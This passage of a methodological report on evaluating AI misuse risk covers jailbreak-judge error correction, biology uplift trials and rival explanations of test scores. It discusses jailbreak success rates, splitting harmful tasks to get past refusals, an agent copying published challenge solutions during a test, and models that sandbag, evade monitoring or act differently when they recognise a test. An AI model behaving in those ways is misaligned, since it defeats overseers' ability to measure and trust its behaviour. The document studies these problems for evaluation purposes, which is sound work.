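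*Where Does the Audio Jailbreak Live?* (2026), a study of attacks on an audio model, used a person's labels of 120 responses to estimate the judge's error rates. Correcting for those errors raised the attack success rate from 0.767 to about 0.87 (estimated range 0.83 to 0.95), because the judge missed more successes than it wrongly flagged. Only 21 of the labelled responses were harmless, and the judge wrongly flagged two of them, so the true false positive rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 1% to 30%.

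A simpler correction multiplies the score by the judge's precision, the share of counted successes that are real. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (2026) recommends this, along with reporting how many real successes the judge misses. The correction doesn't restore those missed successes, so Model B's score of 0.60, with a precision of 0.75, becomes 0.45 rather than 0.50. Precision also depends on the attack's true success rate. The same judge's precision would fall to 0.03 if the true rate were 0.01, so evaluators can't measure precision on one attack and apply it to another that succeeds much less often.

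The full correction becomes unstable when TPR and FPR are close together, because it divides by the difference between them. Lee and colleagues give its approximate variance as

$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat\alpha) \approx \frac{\dfrac{\text{ASR}(1-\text{ASR})}{n} + (1-\hat\alpha)^2\dfrac{\text{FPR}(1-\text{FPR})}{m_0} + \hat\alpha^2\dfrac{\text{TPR}(1-\text{TPR})}{m_1}}{(\text{TPR}-\text{FPR})^2},$$

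where $n$ is the number of responses in the test, and $m_0$ and $m_1$ are the numbers of harmless and harmful responses that people labelled. Suppose an evaluator tests Model B with 150 requests and has people label 100 responses of each kind. The margin of error on the corrected rate is about 16 points either way, twice that of the raw score. If the judge's TPR were 0.55 and its FPR 0.45, the margin would be more than 100 points, and the corrected score would be useless. A judge with those rates is right 55% of the time on a balanced set, which is about how well the judges in *A Coin Flip for Safety* did on their filtered responses.

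Because labelling is expensive, evaluators may want to estimate a judge's error rates once and use them for every model. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, shows that this can produce wrong comparisons, though he tested exam questions rather than harmful requests. On biology questions, one judge's TPR exceeded its FPR by 0.38 for one model's answers but by only 0.09 for another's. In his case study, a comparison corrected with shared error rates put the wrong model ahead with high confidence. In a simulation with a weak judge and a large difference between models, the shared correction was worse than no correction. Evaluators should therefore label responses from each model, and from each attack method they compare, at least until they have shown that the judge's error rates are stable.

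### Whether refusal is the right construct

Most studies of attacks treat a model as safe if it refuses harmful requests. An evaluator could measure refusal perfectly and still learn little about misuse, because an attacker who gets an answer may not get a useful one. In *The Jailbreak Tax*, Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025) trained models to refuse harmless questions whose answers are easy to check, in subjects such as biology and mathematics, and then tried eight attack methods. All eight got past the refusals in mathematics, but the accuracy of the answers fell by as much as 92%. Scoring by refusal would have counted the wrong answers as successful attacks. The loss varied between attacks, and an evaluator can't infer from the mathematics results how much accuracy an attacker would lose on a question about pathogens.

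If human labellers are looking for compliance, their labels don't show whether the model helped. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, labellers could mark malicious code as harmful even if it would not run. The study's corrected rates are therefore better measures of compliance than the uncorrected rates, but they have the same limitation.

Refusal rates can also understate the danger. An attacker can divide a harmful project into small, innocent-looking requests, and the model may answer them all. *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi et al., 2025) built sets of tasks that leading models consistently refused when asked directly and that weaker models with downloadable weights could not do. It found that dividing up the tasks was an effective way to get help with them. A test that scores each request separately would record no successful attacks, because none of the requests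 is harmful by itself. To detect this kind of misuse, the evaluator has to treat the whole project as the attacker's goal and score what the attacker ends up with.

A model that refused everything would get a perfect score. Stanford AIMS Lab therefore recommends including harmless requests that a good model should answer. One existing test set includes the question of how to stab a balloon to make it pop. Harmless requests reveal excessive refusal, but they don't help a judge decide how to score a partial answer. OpenAI's *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) describes training models to give as much help as they safely can, which may mean general information without usable instructions. A judge that counts anything except a refusal as a successful attack would mark many of these answers as safeguard failures, so a model trained this way could become safer and still get a worse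 score.

The main argument for measuring refusal is that almost anyone can recognise a refusal, whereas judging whether a protocol would work takes a specialist. Measuring refusal may be enough for a developer who wants to know whether an update has made a model less likely to refuse a fixed list of requests. To support a claim about misuse, an evaluator can keep the formal threat model but redefine its goals as whole projects and success as correct, usable help. This takes more work and still doesn't show what the attacker could have achieved without the model.

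Despite these objections, people can still use red-teaming to discover weaknesses, as Chouldechova and colleagues acknowledge. If a tester gets dangerous instructions on the four-hundredth attempt, the developer has something to fix, whatever the average success rate. The tester has to show that the instructions are really dangerous, but doesn't need a representative set of requests or a comparable number of attempts.

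## Running human uplift trials

Researchers run human uplift trials to find out what an attacker could have done without the model. By early 2025, leading models were outscoring expert virologists on written questions. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, explains that these scores did not show whether a novice could use AI to do laboratory work they could not otherwise do (2026).

### From recruitment to comparison

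Researchers recruit people who resemble the attacker in the threat model and assign each of them at random to one of two groups. One group can use AI models and the internet, and the other can use only the internet. Both groups attempt the same tasks, and someone who doesn't know which group produced which piece of work scores the results. The difference between the groups' success rates estimates the uplift, but researchers often report a ratio as well. If $x_1$ of the $n_1$ people with AI succeed, and $x_0$ of the $n_0$ people without it, then

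$$\text{risk ratio} = \frac{x_1/n_1}{x_0/n_0}.$$

The risk ratio is a medical term, but here it means the success rate with AI divided by the success rate without it. A value of 1 means the two rates are equal.

Random assignment matters because people who choose to use AI may also be more motivated or better at following instructions. Randomisation makes the groups alike on average, even in ways that nobody measured. If the groups' results then differ by more than chance would explain, the AI is the likely cause.

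*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) adapts 33 guidelines for uplift trials from fields such as medicine and psychology, though nobody has tested whether following them produces better research. One problem it covers is that people in the control group may use AI anyway. If a share $c$ of them do, and benefit as much as the AI group, the trial will on average show only $1-c$ of the true uplift. For example, if a quarter of the control group used AI, a true gain of 20 percentage points would appear as 15. This error is dangerous in misuse testing because it makes a model look safer than it is.

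Participants in an uplift trial know whether they have AI, because a chatbot has no equivalent of a placebo. They may try harder or give up sooner because of what they expect from AI. Researchers can still hide the assignments from the people who score the work.

The guidelines also warn about outcomes that AI improves without improving the skill they are supposed to measure. For example, a model can make an attack plan longer and more fluent, and a grader may give it a higher score for that. Answers copied from a model are harder to handle. They should not count in a study of what people learn, but an attacker with access to the model doesn't need to learn anything, so a copied answer is real uplift if it is correct and the attacker can act on it.

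### Eight weeks in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of physical laboratory work. The researchers recruited 153 people in the Boston area with at most two weeks' hands-on experience of the relevant techniques. Most were undergraduates, and half studied biological subjects. Participants could attend 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory over eight weeks in the summer of 2025.

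Participants used harmless materials to attempt five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. After learning to measure small volumes of liquid, they had to keep human cells alive, assemble DNA, produce a harmless virus and measure a quantity of RNA. The researchers gave them goals but no protocols, and participants had to find the right materials in an inventory that also listed irrelevant ones. They could try each task as often as they liked.

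The AI group could use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers (filters that block dangerous conversations) switched off. For the internet group, the researchers blocked AI tools, including the AI summaries in search results. Four of the 76 people in this group later reported occasionally using AI to study, but excluding them did not change any conclusion.

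An independent statistician randomly assigned participants to groups using a public source of random numbers and time stamps that the researchers had registered beforehand, so nobody could repeat the draw until they liked the result. Two coordinators collected the participants' samples and mixed them before scoring, so the other staff did not know which group each sample came from. The researchers made one late change, lowering the threshold for success at virus production to a fifth of the original, which was unrealistic with the supplied materials. They did this before anyone analysing the results knew the assignments, so they could not have chosen the new threshold to favour a group.

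The main outcome was completing the three core tasks: cell culture, DNA assembly and virus production.

| Outcome | AI and internet | Internet only | Risk ratio | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) | 0.79 (95% interval 0.24 to 2.62) | 0.759 |
| Cell culture, everyone | 68.8% | 55.3% | 1.25 | 0.059 |
| Cell culture, regular attenders | 51 of 64 (79.7%) | 40 of 64 (62.5%) | 1.28 | 0.025 |

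The AI group did slightly worse on the main outcome, but with only nine successes in total, different results for one or two people could have reversed the order. The interval is consistent with AI cutting the completion rate by three quarters or raising it more than two and a half times.

Cell culture is the best evidence that the models helped, and the AI group also finished it about six days earlier. However, the difference in success is statistically significant only among people who attended at least 35 sessions, and excluding the others weakens the protection that randomisation gives. For example, if AI kept some struggling people from quitting, the regular attenders in the two groups would no longer be alike. The researchers also tested several tasks without adjusting for the number of tests. A p-value of 0.025 does not meet the threshold of $p < 0.005$ that *Principles and Guidelines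 for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* sets for new claims about the effects of AI.

Hong and colleagues tested only for improvement, which matches the usual meaning of uplift. Their test could not have shown that AI made people significantly worse, a real possibility because the models often gave participants wrong DNA sequences and materials. Between the second and eighth weeks, participants with AI became less confident in its help, while those without it became more confident that it would have helped. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

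### What 153 people could reveal

Statistical power is the probability that a trial finds a significant difference when there is a real difference of a given size. It depends on the base rate, which here is the success rate without AI. For success rates $p_0$ without AI and $p_1$ with it, a one-sided test at the 5% level has power of about

$$\Phi\left(\frac{p_1-p_0}{\sqrt{\dfrac{p_0(1-p_0)}{n_0}+\dfrac{p_1(1-p_1)}{n_1}}}-1.645\right),$$

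where $\Phi$ gives the probability that a standard normal variable falls below the value in brackets. The table applies this formula to the laboratory trial, with $p_0 = 6.6\%$, $n_0 = 76$ and $n_1 = 77$.

| True success rate with AI | Ratio to the internet group | Power |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.5 | 19% |
| 13% | 2 | 39% |
| 20% | 3 | 79% |
| 26% | 4 | 96% |

Researchers usually aim for power of at least 80%, which the trial had only for effects of about threefold or more. If AI had truly doubled the completion rate, the trial would more likely than not have missed it. Hong and colleagues similarly calculated 36% power to detect a doubling of the odds of success and 73% to detect a tripling. With five successes in the internet group, the AI group would have needed about 13 for the difference to be significant.

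The researchers had planned for a much higher base rate. Their pilot simulations suggested that 18.8% of participants would succeed without AI and 40.4% with it, a difference they could detect with 90% power using 75 people per group. Outside forecasters also expected more successes than there were. At the actual base rate, a trial would need about 250 people per group to detect a doubling with 80% power, and about 1,300 per group to detect a 1.4-fold gain, with each person spending eight weeks in a laboratory.

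Active Site, which ran the trial, interprets the result in *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* as giving "some confidence there was not a large effect". That is fair if "large" means threefold or more. But the result does not show that a doubling is unlikely, and a doubling could matter if many people made attempts.

The stricter threshold of $p < 0.005$ would roughly double the number of participants a trial needs. It guards against false claims that AI helps, but in misuse testing a missed danger may be the worse mistake. A p-value above 0.005, or above 0.05, is not by itself evidence of safety. To claim that a model is safe, an evaluator should decide in advance how much uplift would be acceptable, then check whether the whole confidence interval lies below that amount.

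Hypothesis tests are of little use in very small trials. In a pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory, about ten employees with no laboratory experience had to get bacteria to produce a protein, with or without an AI model. If researchers split ten people evenly, even four successes with the model and one without give a one-sided p-value of 0.10. At this size, researchers may learn more by recording where each person got stuck, what they asked the model and whether they could use the answer. Those observations can't establish how much uplift there is, but they can show which step a larger trial should measure and whether the tasks are too hard.

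After seeing the results, Hong and colleagues also tried to get more information from their 153 participants by combining all five tasks in a statistical model in which evidence about one task informs the estimates for the others. They estimated that AI makes success at a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% range of 0.74 to 2.62 and an 85.5% probability that AI helps at all. (The upper limit matches the main result's by coincidence.) The estimate is more precise because the model assumes that AI's effects on different tasks are related. If AI helps with cell culture but misleads people about DNA, an average over the tasks won't describe either one well.

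The step-by-step results also hint that AI helped. The AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, all except the final step of DNA assembly. These results are weaker evidence than 21 separate experiments would be, because anyone who reaches the fifth step of a task has already completed the first four, so a small early lead can show up again at later steps. Based on how far people progressed, the researchers put the probability that AI helped at between 81% and 96%, depending on the task. AI seems likely to have helped people get started, but the evidence is too weak to show that it helped them finish.

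The trial also didn't require participants to obtain materials secretly, build a laboratory or join the tasks into one continuous project, as a real attack would. But they had to work alone in fixed hours, with only four hours' training in using AI. Two in five of the AI group never uploaded an image to a model, although a photograph of the cells might have helped it diagnose a problem. Participants who used AI more did not do significantly better at cell culture, but this doesn't show that more use has no benefit, because people who were struggling may have asked for more help.

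### Fifty-seven novices at a computer

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* found a much larger effect on tasks done at a computer. Its 57 novices worked on eight sets of biology questions and problems, including the Virology Capabilities Test. Participants with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with the internet alone (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87).

*Novice Uplift?*, a critique of the trial, points out that the scores behind this ratio were low, at about 5% without AI and 17% with it. The gain is about 12 percentage points. Dividing these scores gives 3.4 rather than 4.16, a difference too large to come from rounding alone. The reported ratio may come from a calculation that adjusts for differences between questions or participants.

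Many of the questions were hard even for experts, so a score of 17% is not necessarily a poor result. Novices with AI beat the expert scores on three of the four question sets where a comparison was possible. However, the experts had 15 to 30 minutes for each question, and the novices may have had longer. If they did, their higher scores could be partly due to the extra time.

The models often did better alone than the novices did with them. Some participants must have prompted the models poorly, rejected correct answers or chosen the wrong answer when the models disagreed. Such a trial therefore measures what its participants got out of the models, which can be much less than a more skilled user would get. Uplift on written questions may also be easy to produce, because when the model can answer by itself, the person only has to pass the answer on.

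Although the trial's sample totaled 57, the results for the written and multiple-choice questions depend heavily on ten people without a scientific background, who answered them over two months. Each person alternated between working with and without AI, which cancels out differences in ability between people, but the researchers set the order by a fixed rule rather than at random. Participants might also have learned a fact from AI in one task and remembered it in a later task without AI, which would make the uplift look smaller.

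The other 47 participants had scientific backgrounds and could program. Most did a single task from one of two sets, either with or without AI, so each combination of task set and AI access had about 12 people on average. Some participants in the trial had evaluated AI models or written prompts for them before, so they were novices in biology but not in AI.

Cheating was also harder to prevent than in the laboratory. The researchers told the control group to avoid search results written by AI and recorded all use of the models on their own platform, but could not rule out use elsewhere. A few participants found published test questions online, so the researchers stopped collecting data on one set of questions early and asked participants not to look at answers to the other. They thought cheating was unlikely because most participants doing the written tasks worked on site and were paid by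 the hour, with no bonus for good scores.

### Why the two results differ

| | Laboratory trial | Computer-based trial |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Hands-on work, from measuring liquids to producing a harmless virus | Written questions, programming and design problems |
| Participants | 153, mostly undergraduates, half studying biological subjects | 10 without scientific backgrounds and 47 with scientific and programming backgrounds |
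| Time | Up to 156 hours over eight weeks | Up to 13 hours for the longest tasks |
| Models | Leading models of mid-2025, with safety classifiers off | Many of the same models, with safeguards on |
| Assignment | Random | Alternating for 10 people, random for 47 |
| Outcome | Completing all three core tasks | Accuracy |
| Ratio, AI to internet only | 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) | 4.16 (2.63 to 6.87) |
| Success or accuracy, AI against internet only | 5.2% against 6.6% | 17% against 5% |

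The models can't explain much of the gap, since both trials used o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4. The safeguards can't explain much of it either, because they were on in the trial that found more uplift. Nearly 90% of that trial's participants reported little difficulty getting dual-use information despite the safeguards. Chance is also an unlikely explanation, because the laboratory trial, though too small to detect a doubling, would have detected a 4.16-fold gain about 97% of the time.

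Part of the gap comes from the choice of statistic. In the internet group, 55.3% of participants succeeded at cell culture, so the risk ratio could not have exceeded 1.81 even if everyone with AI had succeeded. In percentage points, the gain at cell culture was 13.5, slightly more than the 12 points on the computer tasks. The odds of success have no such ceiling, and AI still raised them more on the computer tasks (by a factor of about 3.9) than at cell culture (1.8). A reader who compares only 0.79 with 4.16 will overestimate how differently AI affects the two kinds of work.

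Differences between the tasks are the best explanation for the remaining difference in results. A written question requires only a correct answer, while laboratory work also requires someone to carry out the procedure, notice when it goes wrong and try again. The main laboratory outcome also required success at three such tasks. But the trials differed in too many ways for a comparison between them to prove this explanation. A better test would give the same novices written questions about a procedure and then have them perform it, with and without AI. If AI raised the written scores but not the rate of successful procedures, differences between participants could not be the reason.

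### Wrong advice or unpractised hands

Tacit knowledge is a common explanation for the laboratory result. Olvera argues in *Tacit Knowledge* that laboratory skill comes from years of failure under a mentor, and that finding instructions isn't the hard part. Even moving a liquid accurately depends on its thickness, the position of the instrument and the speed of the hand. If a lack of tacit knowledge is the main obstacle, better models will help novices only a little, because that knowledge isn't written down.

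Transcripts of participants' conversations with AI suggest another obstacle. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) reports an analysis of these transcripts by SecureBio and RAND. The analysis focused on the DNA assembly task, where participants had to choose the right pieces of DNA from a bank of 17, and a method of joining them, before doing any work by hand. The choice required only a careful reading of the sequences, so a good model should have been able to help.

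Of the 77 people in the AI group, 60 requested materials, and their laboratory notebooks showed that only 29 of them tried something that could have worked in their last attempt. Another 27 used a wrong combination of pieces, and four used the right pieces with the wrong method. The original data had made hands-on skill look like the bottleneck, because 56 of the 60 requests included the right pieces but only 12 people made the correct products. But many participants had requested several pieces, so the requests did not show which ones they used.

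| | Number | Share who succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Requested the right pieces, in the original data | 56 | 12 of 56 (21%) |
| Used the right pieces and method in their last attempt | 29 | 12 of 29 (41%) |

Of the 48 people who requested materials and failed, 31 had used an approach that could not have worked however skilfully they carried it out, so lack of practice at the bench can't fully explain their failure. Hong and colleagues had already noticed that the models often suggested wrong sequences and materials, but the notebooks show how often people acted on a wrong choice in the laboratory.

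The new figures don't show that 41% of novices would succeed with perfect advice, because people who recognised the right approach may also have been more careful at the bench, and some of the other 31 would probably have made practical mistakes too. The figures also cover only people with AI, so working out how the errors affected uplift would require comparing them with the internet group's choices. If the internet group chose wrongly just as often, the models gave people no advantage at this step, but if it did so less often, AI may have made people's choices worse.

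Rodriguez and colleagues report that models from 2026 no longer make several of the consequential mistakes and cope better with poorly written questions. They expect that trials with newer models could show greater uplift. The prediction is reasonable, but checking a model's advice on a computer doesn't show that a novice will understand it, follow it and complete the work.

Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026), scientists at SecureBio, go further in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*. They argue that the simplest route to biological misuse needs only basic laboratory skills, so society should not rely on inexperience for its security. The cell culture result gives them some support. Researchers had expected this task to depend on a mentor's guidance, but more than half of the internet group managed it without AI or a teacher. However, the 17 people who failed despite using the right pieces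 and method lend some support to Olvera's argument. Both obstacles seem to be real, but the trial can't show how much each would matter to someone using a current model.

### Trials with 2026 models

The main results here come from models more than a year old, and no public trial appears to have tested what novices can do in a laboratory with models released in 2026. As developers released new models during the two trials, Hong and colleagues added GPT-5 partway through, and participants in the computer-based trial gained access to Claude Opus 4 halfway through. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends keeping model versions fixed so that readers know which model caused an effect. Adding new models better reflects an attacker who would switch to the best one available, but the trial then measures the combined effect of several models.

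Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a quick trial in which ten people used an early version of the company's new Beam model and ten used Kimi K3, a rival model. Each participant planned how to reconstruct a virus that could serve as a weapon, and evaluators checked the plans for 14 elements that a successful protocol would need. Nobody did any laboratory work. Reflection acknowledges that the study was not statistically significant and that one participant was a significant outlier, but writes that "neither model offers material bio uplift to novice threat actors".

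The design can't support that conclusion because no group worked without AI. Suppose novices with the internet alone would have included two of the 14 elements, while those with either model included eight. The two models would look the same even though both had provided substantial uplift. The comparison could show whether Beam adds to what people can already get from Kimi K3, which matters when deciding whether to release Beam. But with ten people per group and an outlier, it could miss even a large difference.

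Reflection says it is in the early stages of laboratory trials for more capable models. Repeating the 2025 trial with the same tasks and a current model would also test the explanation from the transcripts, that wrong advice was the main obstacle. If it was, many more participants should choose the right pieces of DNA, and more should finish. If more chose correctly but the completion rate barely changed, the main difficulty would be the lab work. To tell these outcomes apart, the researchers would need to record what participants used as well as what they requested, and recruit enough people to detect a difference when the base rate may again be close to 7%.

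## Ruling out other explanations of a score

Leaked questions can raise a model's score on a test, and refusals can lower it, without any difference in what the model can do. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Intervention*, a textbook chapter on causal reasoning, states the general requirement: a model's training and design should affect its score only through the ability that the test is meant to measure. Any other route is a rival explanation of the score. The table lists the main ones for a test of ability. (Judge errors and gaps in coverage are rival explanations too, but they need different checks.)

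| Rival explanation | Error in the score | Check |
|---|---|---|
| The model saw the questions in training | Too high | Use new or private questions |
| The model found the answers during the test | Too high | Read the logs, or use problems with no published solution |
| The answer options contain clues | Too high | Show the model only the options |
| The grader marked refusals as wrong | Too low | Test a version without refusal training |
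| The prompts or tools were poor | Too low | Try several set-ups |
| The budget was too small | Too low | Raise it until the score stops rising |
| The model deliberately underperformed | Too low | Train it on similar tasks and test it again |
| The model recognised the test | Either | Compare behaviour in tests and in ordinary use |

### Leaked questions and answers

*What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (Gekker, Segal and colleagues, 2025) describes a task in which a model has to find a flaw in some code and use it to recover hidden information. The model may reproduce the solution from memory if the task was in its training data, or look up the flaw if someone has described it online. In both cases, success shows that the model can exploit a known flaw, but not that it can discover a new one. Blocking internet access prevents the search but makes the test less realistic, because real attackers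 are usually online.

To check whether test questions leaked into a model's training data, Stanford AIMS Lab suggests comparing the model's scores on questions written before and after that data ends. Evaluators can also put a unique string of characters, called a canary, in the test files and check whether the model can reproduce it. If it can, this can show that the model was trained on the files. If it can't, the questions may still have leaked, because people may have copied them without the canary. Another sign of leakage is that a model does much better on particular questions than expected from its overall ability.

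Live hacking competitions provide a steady supply of new problems. Lee, Bae and Yun (2026), in *CTFusion*, entered AI agents in five live competitions in 2025 and also tested them on 180 challenges from competitions held between 2017 and 2023. The agents solved 14.4% of the old challenges but only 6.3% of the live ones. Some of this gap may be due to difficulty. The two sets had broadly similar difficulty ratings, but the ratings are rough because they apply to whole competitions. The three models ranked in the same order on both sets, so the old challenges may still be useful for ranking models even if scores on them exaggerate what the models can do.

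Lee and colleagues found clearer evidence of copying when they gave one agent a web search tool. The agent's success rate on the old challenges rose from 12.59% to 24.07%. The logs recorded 71 attempts to use existing solutions, and in 63 of them the agent copied the answer directly. In another experiment, they told two models not to use any prior knowledge of the challenges, and the success rate fell from 13.6% to 9.7%. This drop is weaker evidence of leakage, because an instruction can't erase a model's memory and may also have discouraged the models from using legitimate knowledge.

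Marking every copied answer as wrong can overcorrect. Anthropic found 11 cases in which Claude Opus 4.6 had reached an answer by an unintended route on BrowseComp, a test of web research. When Anthropic blocked the leaked sources and reran those questions, the model still got eight right, so its overall score fell only from 86.81% to 86.57%. In the same check on Claude Sonnet 4.6, five of 11 answers were still right.

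Developers can also write new questions themselves. OpenAI was concerned that GPT-6 Astra might have seen older software vulnerabilities in training, so it built an additional test for June to August 2026. Private tests like this stay unseen for longer, but outsiders have more trouble checking whether the questions are good.

### Clues in the answer options

A model can sometimes choose the right answer to a multiple-choice question without seeing the question. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper et al., 2025) tested this on the 1,273 biology questions in WMDP, a public benchmark of hazardous knowledge, by giving three models only the four answer options. The models scored between 50% and 55%, while guessing would score about 25%. All three answered the same 405 questions correctly, and the researchers classed these as open to shortcuts.

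The researchers then used the remaining 868 questions as a stricter test. They had trained small models from scratch, some on ordinary data and some on data filtered to remove text about hazardous biology. The table shows how well these models did when they could see the questions.

| Training data | All questions | 405 shortcut questions | 868 remaining questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 52.79% | 73.33% | 43.20% |
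| Strong filter | 39.91% | 49.14% | 34.68% |
| Weak filter | 41.16% | 56.79% | 33.87% |

Reporting only the 52.79% would have overstated the ordinary model's knowledge. But the shortcut questions must also measure some knowledge. When the researchers used the strong filter to remove biology from the training data, the score above guessing fell by about half on both the shortcut questions and the others. If the model had answered the shortcut questions only by noticing clues such as the length of an option, the filter should have made little difference to its score on them.

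One of the questions asks what a viral enzyme does. The right option is the longest, so a model could pick it for its length, but a model that knows virology might also recognise it as the only accurate description. *BenchMarker* (2026), a set of tools for finding flaws in multiple-choice tests, likewise recommends examining how a model answers correctly without the question before concluding that it used a shortcut. Another check is to hide the options and measure the probability the model assigns to each answer. O'Brien and colleagues also did this, after removing 197 questions that make no sense without their options.

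### Refusals marked as wrong answers

Evaluators can calculate how much refusals might have lowered a score. Suppose a model scores $s$ with refusals marked as wrong, and it refused a share $r$ of the questions. If it had answered those questions, its score would have been between $s$ and $s+r$. Meta reports that the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b scored 86.3% on WMDP's biology questions and refused 0.6% of them. Even if Meta marked every refusal as wrong, answering all of those questions correctly would have raised the score only to 86.9%. If a model refused 40% of the questions, the range would be too wide to be useful.

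For multiple-choice questions, *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) avoids the problem of refusals by comparing the probabilities that the model assigns to the four answer letters. It takes the most probable letter as the answer, even if the model would have refused. This method doesn't work for longer tasks, and the evaluator needs access to the probabilities.

Another approach is to leave refused tasks out of the score, but this biases the score if the model refuses some kinds of task more than others. *BioFirewall* (2026) asked models to judge whether biological sequences were hazardous. Claude Opus 4.8 refused 76.4% of the toxins but only 6.6% of the harmless sequences, so its score on the rest would be based mostly on harmless ones.

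Refusals may also be more common among capable models. *A Blind Spot in Alignment* (2026) found that, in part of its sample of 32 models, those that refused more often also produced more harmful biological output. The paper suggests that models with more biological ability trigger more partial refusals but still produce harmful output when they comply. If so, marking refusals as wrong would lower scores most for the most dangerous models.

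For these reasons, developers test versions of their models without refusal training, often called "helpful-only" versions. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic used a helpful-only version of Claude Mythos Preview in an uplift trial on virology protocols. Anthropic also used helpful-only versions to isolate the model's abilities in influence operations and in evading safeguards.

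The main reason to rule out other explanations of a score is that safeguards can change while the underlying ability stays the same. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes them as one model with two levels of safeguards. Fable's safeguards prevent it from performing some biology and cybersecurity tasks, so its failures on those tasks are not evidence that Mythos would fail too. thezvi's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* reports the same arrangement for their successors.

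Attacking the safeguards is a poor substitute for testing a helpful-only version, because the attacks Nikolić and colleagues studied often made answers less accurate. But the helpful-only version may come from an earlier stage of training than the released model, so a developer who relies on it should check that the two models do equally well on harmless tasks.

### Too little effort

A low score may also mean that the evaluators didn't bring out the model's full ability. In the live hacking competitions, Lee and colleagues ran GPT-4.1 in two agent frameworks, the software that lets a model use tools over many steps. It solved 5.11% of the challenges with one and 9.66% with the other. An evaluator who tried only the weaker framework would have reported little more than half the higher score.

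How much the framework changes a score depends on the model. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 5.11% in both frameworks, so evaluators can't measure the benefit of a better framework on one model and add it to another's score. The competitions ended before the researchers could repeat the runs enough times to calculate reliable margins of error, and the models were old when the study appeared in 2026. The study shows that the framework can affect scores, but not how much it affects those of current models.

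Each attempt stopped after about $3 of computing, and running out of budget was one of the most common reasons for failure. The framework that did better overall also reached the budget limit more often because it explored more, so a larger budget might have increased its lead. If a score is still rising when the money runs out, evaluators should report it as what the model achieved for that amount, not as the most it can achieve. They can stop raising the budget when it exceeds what the attacker in the threat model could afford.

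Unfamiliarity with the test format can also lower a score. O'Brien and colleagues tested whether their filtered models lacked biological knowledge or just practice with multiple-choice questions. They trained a filtered model and an unfiltered one on nearly 99,000 multiple-choice examples, with hazardous biology removed. Both improved by only about two points on the 868 questions. The filtered model still did much worse than the unfiltered one, so lack of practice can't explain its low score.

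### Deliberate underperformance

Sandbagging is when a model deliberately performs below its ability on a test. Better prompts may not correct this, because the model could hold back under every prompt. Evaluators sometimes look for signs of sandbagging in the reasoning a model writes before its answer, but that reasoning can be misleading. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra could sandbag without detection when the company pushed it to evade monitoring. The finding doesn't show how often the model sandbags in ordinary tests.

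Further training is a more direct check. If a model is only hiding an ability, a small amount of training on similar tasks may bring it out, whereas a model that lacks the ability should need much more. O'Brien and colleagues continued training their filtered models on up to 300 million tokens of text about biological threats, and the models were slow to acquire the missing knowledge. This is good evidence that the filter had removed the knowledge rather than hidden it. However, the check requires deep access to the model and can produce a more dangerous one.

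### When a model recognises a test

Models increasingly show signs of recognising that they are being tested. They may mention the test in their answers or written reasoning, or researchers may find traces of recognition in their internal activity. "Recognition" here implies nothing about consciousness. The rates in the table come from studies by AI developers, as reported in *Evaluation Awareness* (Vishwarupe and colleagues), *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) and *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (Infobae, 2026).

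| Test | Evidence of recognition | Rate in the test | Rate in real use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding problems (Anthropic) | Internal activity | About 26% | Under 1% |
| Destructive coding (Anthropic) | Internal activity | 16% | Under 1% |
| An alignment test of Claude Opus 4.7 | Statements by the model | About 9% | Not given |
| Behaviour tests of Claude Mythos Preview | Internal activity | About 29% | Not given |
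| Behaviour tests of Claude Mythos 5.2 | Internal activity linked to a choice | 43% | Not given |
| A safety test of six OpenAI models | Statements in written reasoning | 57.0–83.7% | 4.6–23.5% |

These rates measure different things, so they don't form a trend. The 43% for Mythos 5.2 counts only transcripts in which a judge linked the model's apparent recognition of a test to a specific choice it made. By the same measure, the rates were 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. Anthropic also reports that Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned tests significantly more often than earlier models. *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (Constantin, 2026) reports that two Chinese models, Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, also recognize tests.

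Recognition matters to an evaluator only if it changes behaviour. cheema criticises the Mythos 5.2 system card for giving little indication of how much the model's behaviour changed or in which direction. For an earlier model, Opus 4.6, thezvi reports in *Claude Opus 4.6* that suppressing recognition made the model modestly more cooperative with misuse but had little effect on other evaluations. Ordinary tests may therefore have made Opus 4.6 look somewhat safer than it was.

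Recognising a test can also make a model look less safe. OpenAI tested whether six models respected warnings and compared the results with the models' behaviour in similar situations from real use. All six did worse in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points. According to Infobae, the models succeeded in 61.3% of the attempts where they correctly inferred what the test measured, but in only 22.8% of those where they thought it measured resistance to malicious instructions. The real situations matched the test only approximately, so differences between the tasks may explain some of the gap between test and real use.

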